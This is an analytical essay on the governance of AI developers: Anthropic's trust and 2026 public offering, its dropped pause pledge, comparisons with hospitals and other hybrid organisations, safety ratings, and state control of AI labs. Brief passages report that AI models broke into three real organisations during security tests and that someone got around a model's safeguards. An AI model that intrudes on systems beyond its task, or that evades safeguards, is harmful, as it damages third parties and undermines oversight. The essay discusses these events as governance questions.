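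A defeat on the board might not end the dispute, because the founders could try to change the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could amend the arrangements without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. The post by loops found no such power in the company's certificate and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post on the 2026 filing, concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. If so, the trust's final protection would be the employees' refusal to join, and at OpenAI in 2023 the staff sided with the chief executive.

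### What the public offering changed

Anthropic priced its initial public offering on 18 November 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record. Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion of this. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion, including employees' options. Six technology companies, among them Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet, bought a further $26 billion of stock privately.

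Public shareholders can't vote the founders out, so they have little direct power to demand a model release. But they can sell their shares, and a falling share price would hurt employees who hold stock and make it harder to raise money. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. It will need much higher sales to pay for these commitments, and a long halt to its best models would put those sales at risk.

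Anthropic can afford a short halt. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and $69.8 billion of its commitments falls due within a year. With the new money, it could lose several months of growth without running out of cash. Financial pressure is therefore a weak reason to rush a release in 2027, but it could become a serious one if Anthropic keeps signing contracts that assume rapid growth.

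Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power, and each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Their Class N stock gives them hardly any votes, but each stake is far above the 2% threshold, so both could always have met the ownership test for a suit over the public benefit. They are unlikely to bring one, because a halt could reduce both Anthropic's purchases from them and the value of their shares.

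Going public also brings more disclosure. Gadinis expects investors to draw out a good deal of information through their questions, and thinks this could matter as much as the formal structure. But shareholders of a listed company mostly ask about risks to the company, so they might ask fewer questions about a model that harms third parties without much threat to Anthropic's revenue.

The prospectus warns buyers that the structure could produce decisions that conflict with Anthropic's "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Investors who read this can hardly complain later that a safety delay surprised them. The warning therefore makes it easier for the directors to stop a model, but it doesn't require them to.

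### The pause pledge and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it considers necessary as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

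A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while less careful rivals continue, the rivals may build the most powerful systems first, leaving the public no safer. But the new condition removes the promise in the situation where keeping it would hurt Anthropic most. A significant lead is also hard to establish, because several companies are close in ability.

The legal structure did little to protect the pledge. "Responsible development" is broad enough to cover both the old policy and the new one, and directors who sincerely believed the argument about rivals would have met their balancing duty. Even shareholders who met the 2% test, the only one available in February, would have had a weak case. The trust could have objected by removing directors, but that is a drastic response to a change of policy. The pledge would have been harder to drop if Anthropic had needed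 approval from the trust or an outside body to change it.

Even so, Anthropic paused some of its work later that year. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. On 31 August it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated training tasks) for several weeks.

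These pauses show that managers were willing to interrupt valuable work without a binding promise. But they came after a harm and covered only part of the company's training. They also reveal little about the trust's strength, because its powers aren't tested when managers already agree that work should stop. Evidence of those powers would come from a case in which the trust's directors stopped something the founders wanted to continue.

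The prospectus gives other examples of restraint. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to develop image and video generators. Limiting access to Mythos Preview clearly meant accepting fewer customers for the sake of safety. The decision about image and video generators is a less clear example, because Anthropic says it wanted to save computing power for its research and safety priorities, and an ordinary company might also skip a sideline to concentrate on its main product.

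On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei made a broader promise. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. This sounds much like the pledge Anthropic had dropped in February, and it goes further than the October prospectus as Mowshowitz read it. He concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Amodei's statement does not change the company's written policy, and his promise would be more convincing if the board made it one of the objectives it must report on to shareholders.

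### Is the trust too weak or too strong?

Critics who want more weight on safety think the trust is too weak. Gadinis says it can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point, because it cannot make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz says it looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. The trustees in October came from global health, national security, economics and physics, which supports his point. They can consult specialists but might take longer than an AI safety expert would to recognise that a technical finding is alarming.

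Secrecy makes the trust harder to assess. In early October neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement between the trust and the company was public, so outsiders could not tell how many votes it would take to abolish the trust. In the post, loops suspected that the voting agreement might restrict whom the trust could appoint, and called on Anthropic to publish both agreements.

Some academics have the opposite worry, which they call the "Ben & Jerry's risk" in a paper described by Fortune (2026). When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. The academics fear that such guardians can harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors. If they misunderstood a test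 and forced out capable managers as a result, the company might become less safe, and nobody outside could vote the trustees out.

Anthropic's own case for the structure is a better answer to this second group than to the first. In its 2023 account, Anthropic presented the stockholders' power to amend the trust as a "failsafe" against the trustees, and called the arrangement a "modest experiment". The majority needed to amend the trust was to grow as the trustees gained experience and the technology became more powerful. The prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. On this view, the founders protect the mission from the market, with the trust as a backup in case they fail.

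The pledge reduces the founders' financial reason to oppose a halt, but their convictions could also mislead them. They have spent years building these models and may believe that Anthropic must stay ahead for humanity's sake. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University warns that people in Silicon Valley may be so convinced they are doing good that they don't ask how to measure it. A check on the founders is most useful when they are sincere but wrong, and the trust then needs the vote of a director whom the founders helped to approve.

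Power will shift to the trust as the founders leave. Founders lose their place in Founder LLC if they quit, die or sell too many shares, or if the others remove them for cause. The Class F share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders in the LLC for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. The board would also move to staggered three-year terms, which make a hostile takeover harder. But the founders are still in charge and could be for decades, so the trust may not reach its full power until long after the company has decided how to release its most dangerous models.

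## Do hybrid organisations behave more safely than ordinary companies?

The structures at OpenAI and Anthropic are too new to show whether they make a company safer. Hospitals and nursing homes have a longer record, because businesses, charities and governments have run them side by side for decades.

### Hospitals that faced the same incentive

In 1990 California created a scheme that paid hospitals extra for treating poor patients. Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, used the scheme to compare 397 general hospitals, 85 of them government-owned, between 1987 and 1995. To qualify, a hospital had to incur at least 25% of its costs treating patients who were uninsured or covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The following year, it received an extra $240 to $1,052 for each day a Medicaid patient spent there. A typical hospital just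 below the threshold could gain $3 million by attracting a few more poor patients.

The scheme made it possible to test two reasons ownership might matter. If the rule against distributing profits makes managers less interested in money, nonprofit hospitals should have pursued the payments less eagerly than for-profit ones. If nonprofits attract more altruistic managers, they should have spent more of the money on care for the poor.

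Duggan found that both kinds of private hospital drew profitable Medicaid patients away from public hospitals. The public hospitals' share of these patients fell from over 42% to 29% in five years. The private hospitals continued to avoid unprofitable patients, and the public hospitals' share of the uninsured rose from 38% to 48%. Both kinds of private hospital also put most of the new money into financial assets. Public hospitals gained nothing overall, because local governments cut their subsidies, on average, by as much as the scheme paid.

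This is better evidence than most comparisons of ownership, because the same new rule applied to every hospital at the same time. It leaves open whether nonprofit hospitals treat their patients better. Duggan also notes that hospitals receive fewer donations and less volunteer labour than the typical nonprofit, so a food bank might have reacted differently. OpenAI and Anthropic are more like the hospitals, since they depend on sales and investment and compete with ordinary companies. Their legal form alone would be a poor reason to expect them to refuse a large contract that rewarded an early release.

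### Nursing homes

Nonprofits do better in studies of nursing homes, the business that best fits Hansmann's theory that buyers prefer nonprofits when they cannot judge quality. Comondore and colleagues combined 82 studies in a meta-analysis published in the medical journal BMJ in 2009. The table gives their results as reported in *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes.

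| Outcome | Ratio, nonprofit to for-profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More or better-qualified staff | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Pressure ulcers | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Failings found by government inspectors | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |
| Use of physical restraints | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |

All four ratios favour the nonprofits, but the last two intervals include 1, so those differences could be due to chance. In 40 of the studies, every statistically significant measure favoured nonprofit homes, while three studies consistently favoured for-profit ones. Comondore and colleagues estimated that the United States would have 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran all the homes.

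Some of this difference may come from price, since a nursing home that charges less can afford fewer nurses, whoever owns it. Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015), in *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes*, examined the official quality audits of all 10,168 German homes. For-profit homes provided lower quality in five of six categories, but they also charged about 10% less.

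The hospital and nursing-home results are compatible. Duggan measured how managers responded to a new source of money, while Comondore and colleagues compared residents' ordinary care. A nonprofit might staff its wards somewhat better than a business does and still pursue a subsidy just as aggressively. The nursing-home advantage is also only a modest average, so ownership is a weak guide to the quality of a particular home.

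### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Residents of nursing homes are customers, whereas an unsafe AI model may harm people who never dealt with the company that made it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the American mortgage companies that Koppell classed as hybrids, are a closer parallel in this respect. They had private shareholders and a public purpose, and taxpayers bore their losses.

The US government did not formally guarantee the companies' debts, but investors assumed it would rescue them and so lent to them at low interest rates. Both companies built up enormous mortgage businesses with little capital to absorb losses. When house prices fell, that capital ran out. In September 2008 their regulator took control of both, and over the next four years the Treasury put in about $187 billion. The companies later paid the Treasury more than this in dividends, although repayment was uncertain in 2008.

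Economists say that an organisation has a "soft budget constraint" when it can expect someone else to cover its losses. Duggan applied this idea to public hospitals, whose owners took away their gains. At Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, shareholders kept the gains in good years and the state absorbed the losses in the worst year. The companies' public purpose did not make them cautious, and it probably helped convince lenders that the state would rescue them.

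Ordinary banks also needed rescuing that autumn, so the hybrid form cannot explain the whole failure. But the failure does suggest that a public mission can make other people less careful. An investor or a ministry that trusts an AI company because of its mission may ask fewer questions about its tests. A company that expects the state to pay for a disaster also has less reason to prevent one.

### Amoral drift

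The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to give up their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, sets out their argument and applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Suppose that shares in a careful AI company trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to cut safety testing offers $110. A woman with ten shares would gain $100 by selling. She thinks the cuts would be terrible, and would give up $50,000 rather than be the person who let them happen. But if there is only one chance in 100,000 that her shares will decide the outcome, she would give up only 50 cents to avoid that risk, so she sells. Thousands of shareholders who feel the same way also sell. The directors can foresee this, so they cut the testing themselves before any bidder appears, to keep their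 jobs. Hart and Zingales add that directors often believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, which may lead to the same result even if nobody wants to buy the company.

Their remedies include writing the commitment into the company's charter, giving some shares more votes than others, and setting up a board like that of a charitable foundation. Each takes power away from ordinary shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted versions of these remedies, and a hostile bidder could not get control of either by buying ordinary shares.

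According to the Harvard chapter, this leaves out "superstakeholders", the employees and business partners who hold a stake in the company's future profits. An AI company can hardly do without them, because few people can build the best models and few firms can supply enough computing power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees reversed the decision without a vote by threatening to move to Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and one of its suppliers.

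The chapter is convincing about who has power over these companies, but less convincing about how they will use it. The Google employees who objected to Project Maven pressed managers to give up military work rather than to earn more. OpenAI's staff may also have supported Altman out of loyalty, or because they thought he served the mission better than the board did. Still, an employee whose savings depend on the next model has a reason to doubt a tester who wants to delay it. A company worried about drift could pay the people who decide on releases in cash instead of shares.

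### Boards that split into factions

A hybrid's board can also fail because its members cannot work together. Julie Battilana, Anne-Claire Pache and Chloe Lemmel-Hay, writing in Stanford Social Innovation Review, recommend that such a board include people with social experience and people with commercial experience, since either group alone may neglect half of the organisation's purpose. But they have found that these boards often split into a social and a commercial faction, which can prevent the organisation from pursuing its goals at all. They see OpenAI's 2023 crisis as an example of such conflict.

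Their solution depends heavily on whoever leads the board. At IDEES, a French temporary-work company with a social mission and a structure similar to OpenAI's, the chair, Pierre Choux, met directors individually between meetings and explained each side's views to the other. The board often had dinner together after its meetings, and senior managers came to present their plans.

The article does not say how many boards the research covered, and its authors openly advocate hybrid organisations. The advice may also work less well for a stop decision. Directors who trust each other and the managers are less likely to split, but they may be slower to believe a tester who thinks the managers have missed something. A temporary-work company can usually wait for consensus, but an AI company two weeks from a release may need a director who is willing to dissent.

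### Three AI companies under commercial pressure

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, asks whether the structures of AI companies affect what they do. Her report for the AI Now Institute compares Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic. All three say they want to benefit humanity. Lévesque concludes that all three put their financial interests first whenever these conflict with that mission. She points to the cost of training and running AI systems, which makes the companies depend on investors. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

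The AI companies' retreat from their pause pledges supports Duggan's finding. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. Two of these companies are hybrids and two are ordinary businesses, but they reacted to the same competition in much the same way, as the private hospitals in Duggan's study did. Four companies are a very small sample, but few other events have put the same pressure on both kinds of AI company.

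Lévesque's conclusion is too sweeping, though. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. One could reply that these sacrifices were small, or that they made commercial sense because they protected the companies' reputations. But if every sacrifice counts as good business, no evidence could show that a company had ever put its mission first. It would be safer to conclude that hybrid organisations usually put money first when a great deal of it is at stake.

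### What the safety ratings show

Two ratings cover more companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the AI Safety Index of July 2026, using 37 indicators that include test results and past incidents as well as policies. Five companies appear in both ratings.

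| Company | Form | Safety policy, 2025 | Index, 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Charity-controlled company | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | Ordinary company | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | Ordinary company | 16% | 0.65 |

Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second in both ratings. Two companies can occupy 66 different pairs of places on a list of twelve (12 × 11 ÷ 2), so if a company's form had no effect and every ranking were equally likely, the two hybrids would take the top two places 1.5% of the time. On the Index's list of nine, which has 36 possible pairs, they would do so 2.8% of the time. Both figures are below the 5% threshold that researchers commonly use for statistical significance.

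These percentages depend heavily on which companies are included. The Index includes four companies, among them DeepSeek and Mistral, that have not published a safety framework. If we compare the hybrids only with Google DeepMind and Meta, their closest rivals in the Index, they would have a one-in-six chance of ranking at the top by luck. If we compare them only with Google DeepMind, that chance rises to one in three.

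The result also depends on which companies count as hybrids. xAI was a benefit corporation until May 2024, and the Future of Life Institute reports that it still described itself as one in court a year later. If xAI counts as a third hybrid, the hybrids came first, second and seventh in the Index, for a total of 10. Of the 84 ways to place three companies on a list of nine, 11 give a total of 10 or less, so chance would produce a result at least this good 13% of the time. Leaving xAI out makes hybrids look better because it excludes the low rank of a company that gave up the form.

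The two ratings are not independent confirmations either. They cover many of the same companies, and the Index took indicators and evidence for one of its six domains from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their scoring. The Index also gives credit for legal structures that put safety ahead of profit, so hybrids gain some points simply for being hybrids. This probably did not decide the order. When I convert only the published grades for the other five domains back into points, Anthropic still leads with about 2.5, ahead of OpenAI with 2.1 and Google DeepMind with 2.0.

 

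The two hybrids in the Index are also further apart (0.38 points) than OpenAI and Google DeepMind (0.27). Even the best policy met only about a third of the standard that Stelling and colleagues set, and no company got more than a C+ in the Index.

### Founders' motives

Even if the ranking is not due to chance, the legal form may not have caused it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about safety. People with that worry are more likely to set up a trust, and also to write a detailed safety policy and hire researchers to carry it out. They might have written the policy and hired the researchers just as well in an ordinary company.

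Duggan's second theory raises the same possibility for hospitals, that they differ because different people choose to work in them. He could test it because the state changed the payments for everyone. Nobody has assigned legal forms to AI companies at random, so the nearest substitute is a company that changes its form and keeps its people. OpenAI did roughly this in October 2025, but comparing the Index's last two editions cannot show whether the change made a difference, because the winter 2025 edition already covered the new structure. Using an earlier edition would not settle the question either, because OpenAI's models have become far more capable since.

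### Policies and conduct

Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written down, and they warn that a company may do more or less than its policy promises. xAI promised to share the results of its safety evaluations, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. Anthropic earned its top score with a policy from May 2025 and dropped the pause pledge the following February.

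Companies that publish their whistleblowing policies do not necessarily have better practices. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in the Index that have published theirs. But when the Future of Life Institute scored the policies' content out of ten, using survey disclosures for Google's, Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. The reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had records of handling whistleblowers that did not match their policies.

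The Index also covers conduct, but its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so it misses the break-ins by models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest-ranked companies, which became known only in July. A company that investigates its own models and publishes the results will have more known incidents than one that does neither, so the break-ins do not show that OpenAI and Anthropic are less safe than Google or Meta. A fair comparison would require every developer to look for the same kinds of incident and report them under the same rules.

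## Who is responsible when the state owns, funds or directs an AI laboratory?

Most of the companies that build advanced AI are privately owned, but governments also set up laboratories, pay for their work, test their models and buy their services. Some duties bind only the state, so a court may have to decide whether a laboratory is part of the state before applying those duties to it. American courts have decided this question for a railway and a mortgage company, mainly by looking at who controlled each one.

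### How American courts recognise a public body

Amtrak, the American passenger railway, refused a billboard display by Michael Lebron because it was political. Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government but not from private companies. Congress had created Amtrak in 1970, and the statute stated that it was not a government agency.

In the Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), eight of the nine judges ruled that Amtrak was part of the government anyway. Under their test, a corporation counts as the government for constitutional purposes if the government:

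1. created it by a special law,
2. did so to further governmental objectives, and
3. keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

Otherwise, the judges reasoned, a government could escape its constitutional obligations by setting up a company to do its work. Congress's label still counted for matters that Congress controls, such as whether Amtrak must follow the statute on agency procedures.

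Amtrak's status came up again after Congress gave it and a federal agency joint power to set performance standards for passenger trains, including limits on the delays that freight railways cause. The freight railways objected that a private company in their own industry was helping to regulate them, and an appeals court agreed that this was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in *Dep't of Transp. v. Ass'n of Am. Railroads* (2015) because Amtrak was not really private. The government held most of its stock, the president appointed most of its board, and it had received more than $41 billion in subsidies over 43 years.

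Amtrak therefore counts as public when it rejects a poster or sets standards for trains, but not for the purpose of deciding whether it must follow the procedures required of government agencies. The 2015 ruling established that Amtrak was governmental, but left lower courts to decide whether the standards were lawful in other respects. A state AI laboratory that helped to write safety standards for its private competitors would face the same objection from them that Amtrak faced from the freight railways.

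The requirement of permanent control excludes some bodies that the government runs from day to day. Caroline Herron, a contractor at Fannie Mae, said that the mortgage company had ended her work because she complained that it was wasting public money. By then a federal agency had taken control of Fannie Mae, with no end date. In *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that this control was temporary because its purpose was to restore the company to health. Fannie Mae was therefore still private, and Herron had no free-speech claim against it. The lower court had also found that the Treasury's money did not make the company public (its ruling appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fannie Mae Is Not a Government Actor for Constitutional Purposes*).

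A safety researcher at an AI company could be in Herron's position if the government took the company over in an emergency. If managers dismissed her for warning about a model, she would have to rely on whistleblower laws or her contract, even if a federal official had the final say over the company.

### Applying the test to AI laboratories

A company that earns half its revenue from the Pentagon is still private under the *Lebron* test, because private people founded it under ordinary company law and the Pentagon appoints none of its directors. But a particular act might count as the government's, for instance if officials had compelled it. Courts decide that question under a separate and more difficult body of law.

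A 10% government shareholding makes no difference either. The Justice Department opinion *Holdover and Removal of Members of Amtrak's Reform Board* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2003) quotes the passage of *Lebron* in which the judges distinguished a government that "merely holds some shares" from one that controls a company through its appointees.

If Congress creates a laboratory to develop safe AI and gives the president permanent authority to appoint its board, the laboratory is part of the government whatever the statute calls it, and people who deal with it have constitutional rights against it. Its status also affects decisions to hold back a model. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the president could dismiss Amtrak's directors without giving a reason, because he appointed them and Congress had not restricted their removal. If Congress did not restrict the removal of the laboratory's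 directors either, the president could dismiss them for holding back a model he wanted.

European rules on financial transparency cover more companies. *Commission Directive 2006/111/EC* (2006) defines a business as a "public undertaking" if public authorities can exercise a dominant influence over it through ownership, investment or the rules that govern it. Holding most of the business's capital or votes is normally enough. The table compares the two tests.

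| Arrangement | Part of the US government under *Lebron*? | "Public undertaking" under the EU directive? |
|---|---|---|
| A company with large government contracts | No | Not because of the contracts alone |
| A company in which the state holds 10% of the shares and votes | No | Probably not |
| An existing company whose shares the state buys up | Probably not, because no special law created it | Yes |
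| A laboratory created by law, with a board that the state appoints | Yes | Yes, if it operates as a business |

Anyone drafting a safety law for "public AI laboratories" would therefore have to specify which test decides whether a laboratory is public. Otherwise, a laboratory that the state had rescued could be covered in France but not in the United States.

### When a state answers for a laboratory abroad

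Between states, responsibility depends mainly on which acts count as the state's own. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out rules for deciding this. The rules are not a treaty, but international courts and tribunals often rely on them.

A state is always responsible for its own organs, from a ministry to a city council. Article 5 adds other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they are exercising it. A railway company with its own police acts for the state when its officers arrest someone, but not when its clerks sell a ticket. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

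Support alone does not amount to control. In the 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for that support, but responsible for the rebels' own acts only in the few cases where it had taken part or given directions. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser standard in a case about a different legal question. That standard still required the state to help plan and supervise a force's operations, as well as finance and equip it.

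Suppose an AI company's model breaks into the computers of a foreign hospital. If the company was running its own test, its government contracts would not make the break-in an act of the state. If an intelligence agency had instructed the company to attack that network, the break-in would be attributed to the state under Article 8. If a government institute had been testing the model on the live internet, the break-in would be an act of the state because the institute is a state organ. In the last two cases, the state would be responsible only if the break-in also breached an international obligation.

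This is a form of functional assignment, since responsibility follows the act rather than the type of organisation. Its weakness is that a state could fund a laboratory generously but put no instructions in writing. The hospital's government would then have to prove what officials had told the engineers.

### Government laboratories that contractors run

The United States has long had laboratories that the state owns and private organisations manage. Contractors operate 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, the government owns the site and equipment, but the staff work for Triad National Security, a company formed by two university systems and the research nonprofit Battelle. The department covers the laboratory's costs and pays Triad a fee that depends partly on performance.

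The department also sets the safety rules. Before work starts in a building that handles plutonium, the contractor prepares a detailed safety analysis for the department to approve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial power stations, has no authority over most of this work. A separate safety board can inspect the nuclear weapons sites, but it can only make recommendations to the energy secretary.

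A worker can halt a task that puts someone in imminent danger, the contractor's managers can close a building, and the department can order the contractor to stop work. In June 2013 the director of Los Alamos paused most operations in its plutonium building because of weak precautions against an accidental nuclear chain reaction. The building took more than three years to return to full operation. AI companies' safety policies are supposed to produce this kind of decision, in which a contractor stopped work that its only important customer needed.

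Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, however, the department indemnifies its contractors, covering the public's claims against them after a nuclear accident. The limit on this coverage was $10 billion in 2005 and rises with inflation. The department pays even if the contractor was careless, so victims' compensation does not depend on whether a small operating company has enough money.

To keep contractors careful despite the indemnity, Congress in 1988 let the department fine those who break nuclear safety rules. It exempted the operators of several laboratories, most of them nonprofits, but in 2005 it replaced the exemption with a cap, so that a nonprofit's fines cannot exceed the fee it earns in a year. Here a legal form clearly reduces accountability, since plutonium is equally dangerous whether or not the operator is a nonprofit.

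Withholding the fee can be a stronger sanction. In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground store, which then closed for almost three years. The Department of Energy withheld about 90% of the contractor's fee for that year, although taxpayers still paid for the clean-up.

AI companies now work with these laboratories too. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. That November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a plan to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single AI platform. Twenty-four organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, soon signed agreements to collaborate on it.

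In such a project, a company trains the model, a contractor's staff use it, and the department owns the computer. The contractor can stop an experiment and the department can switch off the computer, but usually only the company can correct the model. Compensation is the least settled of the six safety tasks, because the Price-Anderson Act covers nuclear accidents, not damage caused by software. A hospital harmed by the model would have to sue under ordinary law, and the contracts between the three parties might determine who ultimately paid.

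Congress could create a similar indemnity for AI. It would make payment more certain, but AI companies could then expect the state to cover their losses, much as Fannie Mae's lenders did. The nuclear indemnity comes with inspections, fines and safety analyses that the department must approve. An AI indemnity that lacked these would protect the companies but give the state little control over the risk it had taken on.

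### State testers that need the companies' consent

In November 2023 the UK and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced AI models, and Japan set one up in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, describe all three as technical government bodies without regulatory powers. Besides testing, the institutes do research, help develop standards and bring governments and companies together. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

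The state wholly owns and funds these institutes. They depend on private companies for the models they test, although the binary picture might lead people to expect them to set and enforce limits. A company can decide how early to share a model and how much of it testers may see. An institute that publishes a harsh report may get less access next time.

Critics cited by Araujo and colleagues worried that closeness to industry could affect the institutes' impartiality, though the closeness had also been productive. Some institutes were better equipped than others to resist pressure. The British one had around £100 million until 2030 and dozens of researchers, while the American one started with $10 million and about a dozen staff. With public money, an institute does not need company fees, but a company can still refuse it access to a model.

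Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, traces this dependence to how the technology was funded and developed. The US Department of Defense paid for the network that became the internet, and federal agencies defined its protocols, so officials understood how it worked. By contrast, private companies built today's AI models with their own money, and nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024 came from industry. Kim adds that even these companies do not fully understand what their models can do. Full access would therefore help the institutes, but would not let them predict everything a new model might do.

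In June 2026 an American executive order created a voluntary 30-day channel for developers to give the government access to models before release. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the order rejected compulsory licensing, but several AI executives reportedly believed that the government now expected early access anyway. A company that feels unable to refuse is not acting entirely voluntarily, yet the government has not accepted the duties of a licensing authority, such as giving reasons for its decisions.

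The government had temporary restrictions placed on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem too limited to justify the restrictions. Amazon's cloud business, which hosts AI models, had reportedly alerted officials. The Cairo Review could not establish who had the authority to decide, and described a process that companies, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised.

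The state thus stopped a model without clearly giving any official the power to do so. The restriction may have been justified, but a forum such as Congress cannot easily question a decision-maker it cannot identify. Giving CAISI that power would fix this, but the companies may share less with a body that can halt their releases.

### Research institutes founded by Chinese cities

Some Chinese laboratories have been closer to the state from the start. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence opened in 2018 with backing from the national science ministry and the city government, and its partners included universities and companies such as Baidu. Shanghai's city government backed the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020. Both laboratories train large models and publish tests of other developers' models.

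A city government that founds an AI institute wants it to succeed, and may not welcome a finding that the institute's model is unsafe. National regulators provide some separation because they set the rules for releasing AI services to the public. But the city government and the regulators belong to the same party-state, and no independent court or opposition party is likely to challenge them if they agree to overlook a problem.

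Under the international rules, the city government is an organ of the Chinese state, but an institute it supports is not necessarily one. The state would be responsible for a cyberattack that officials had told the institute to carry out, but not automatically for an accident in the institute's own research, even if the city had paid for the computers.

In China, ownership also reveals less about who can stop a model. The Cairo Review describes a policy of "state steering", in which officials influence private laboratories through registration requirements, procurement, access to computing power and informal guidance. Officials can therefore direct a company without buying it. Informal guidance leaves fewer records than a board vote, so outsiders may never learn whether a company or an official decided to release a dangerous model.

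### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's demands

The American state has tried to use its position as a customer to direct a laboratory. By early 2026 Anthropic had installed its Claude models in classified government systems, but did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage, and Anthropic sued.

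The democratic argument favoured the Pentagon, since voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer does not choose which missions its aircraft may fly. The Cairo Review predicts that states will insist more firmly on deciding how AI models are used as they come to depend on them.

But Anthropic was setting conditions on its own product, not deciding military policy for the country, and the Pentagon could buy from OpenAI and others. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, which matters a great deal if the model is to choose targets. And a requirement that use be "lawful" is a weak limit where legislators have not yet considered what the technology can do.

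The state also had powers that no other customer has. A bank that dislikes a supplier's terms can only go elsewhere, but the government can discourage other companies from dealing with that supplier. If officials use such regulatory powers to win a contract dispute, developers may conclude that safety limits are too expensive to keep, which would weaken safety even though no official had decided that the limits were wrong.

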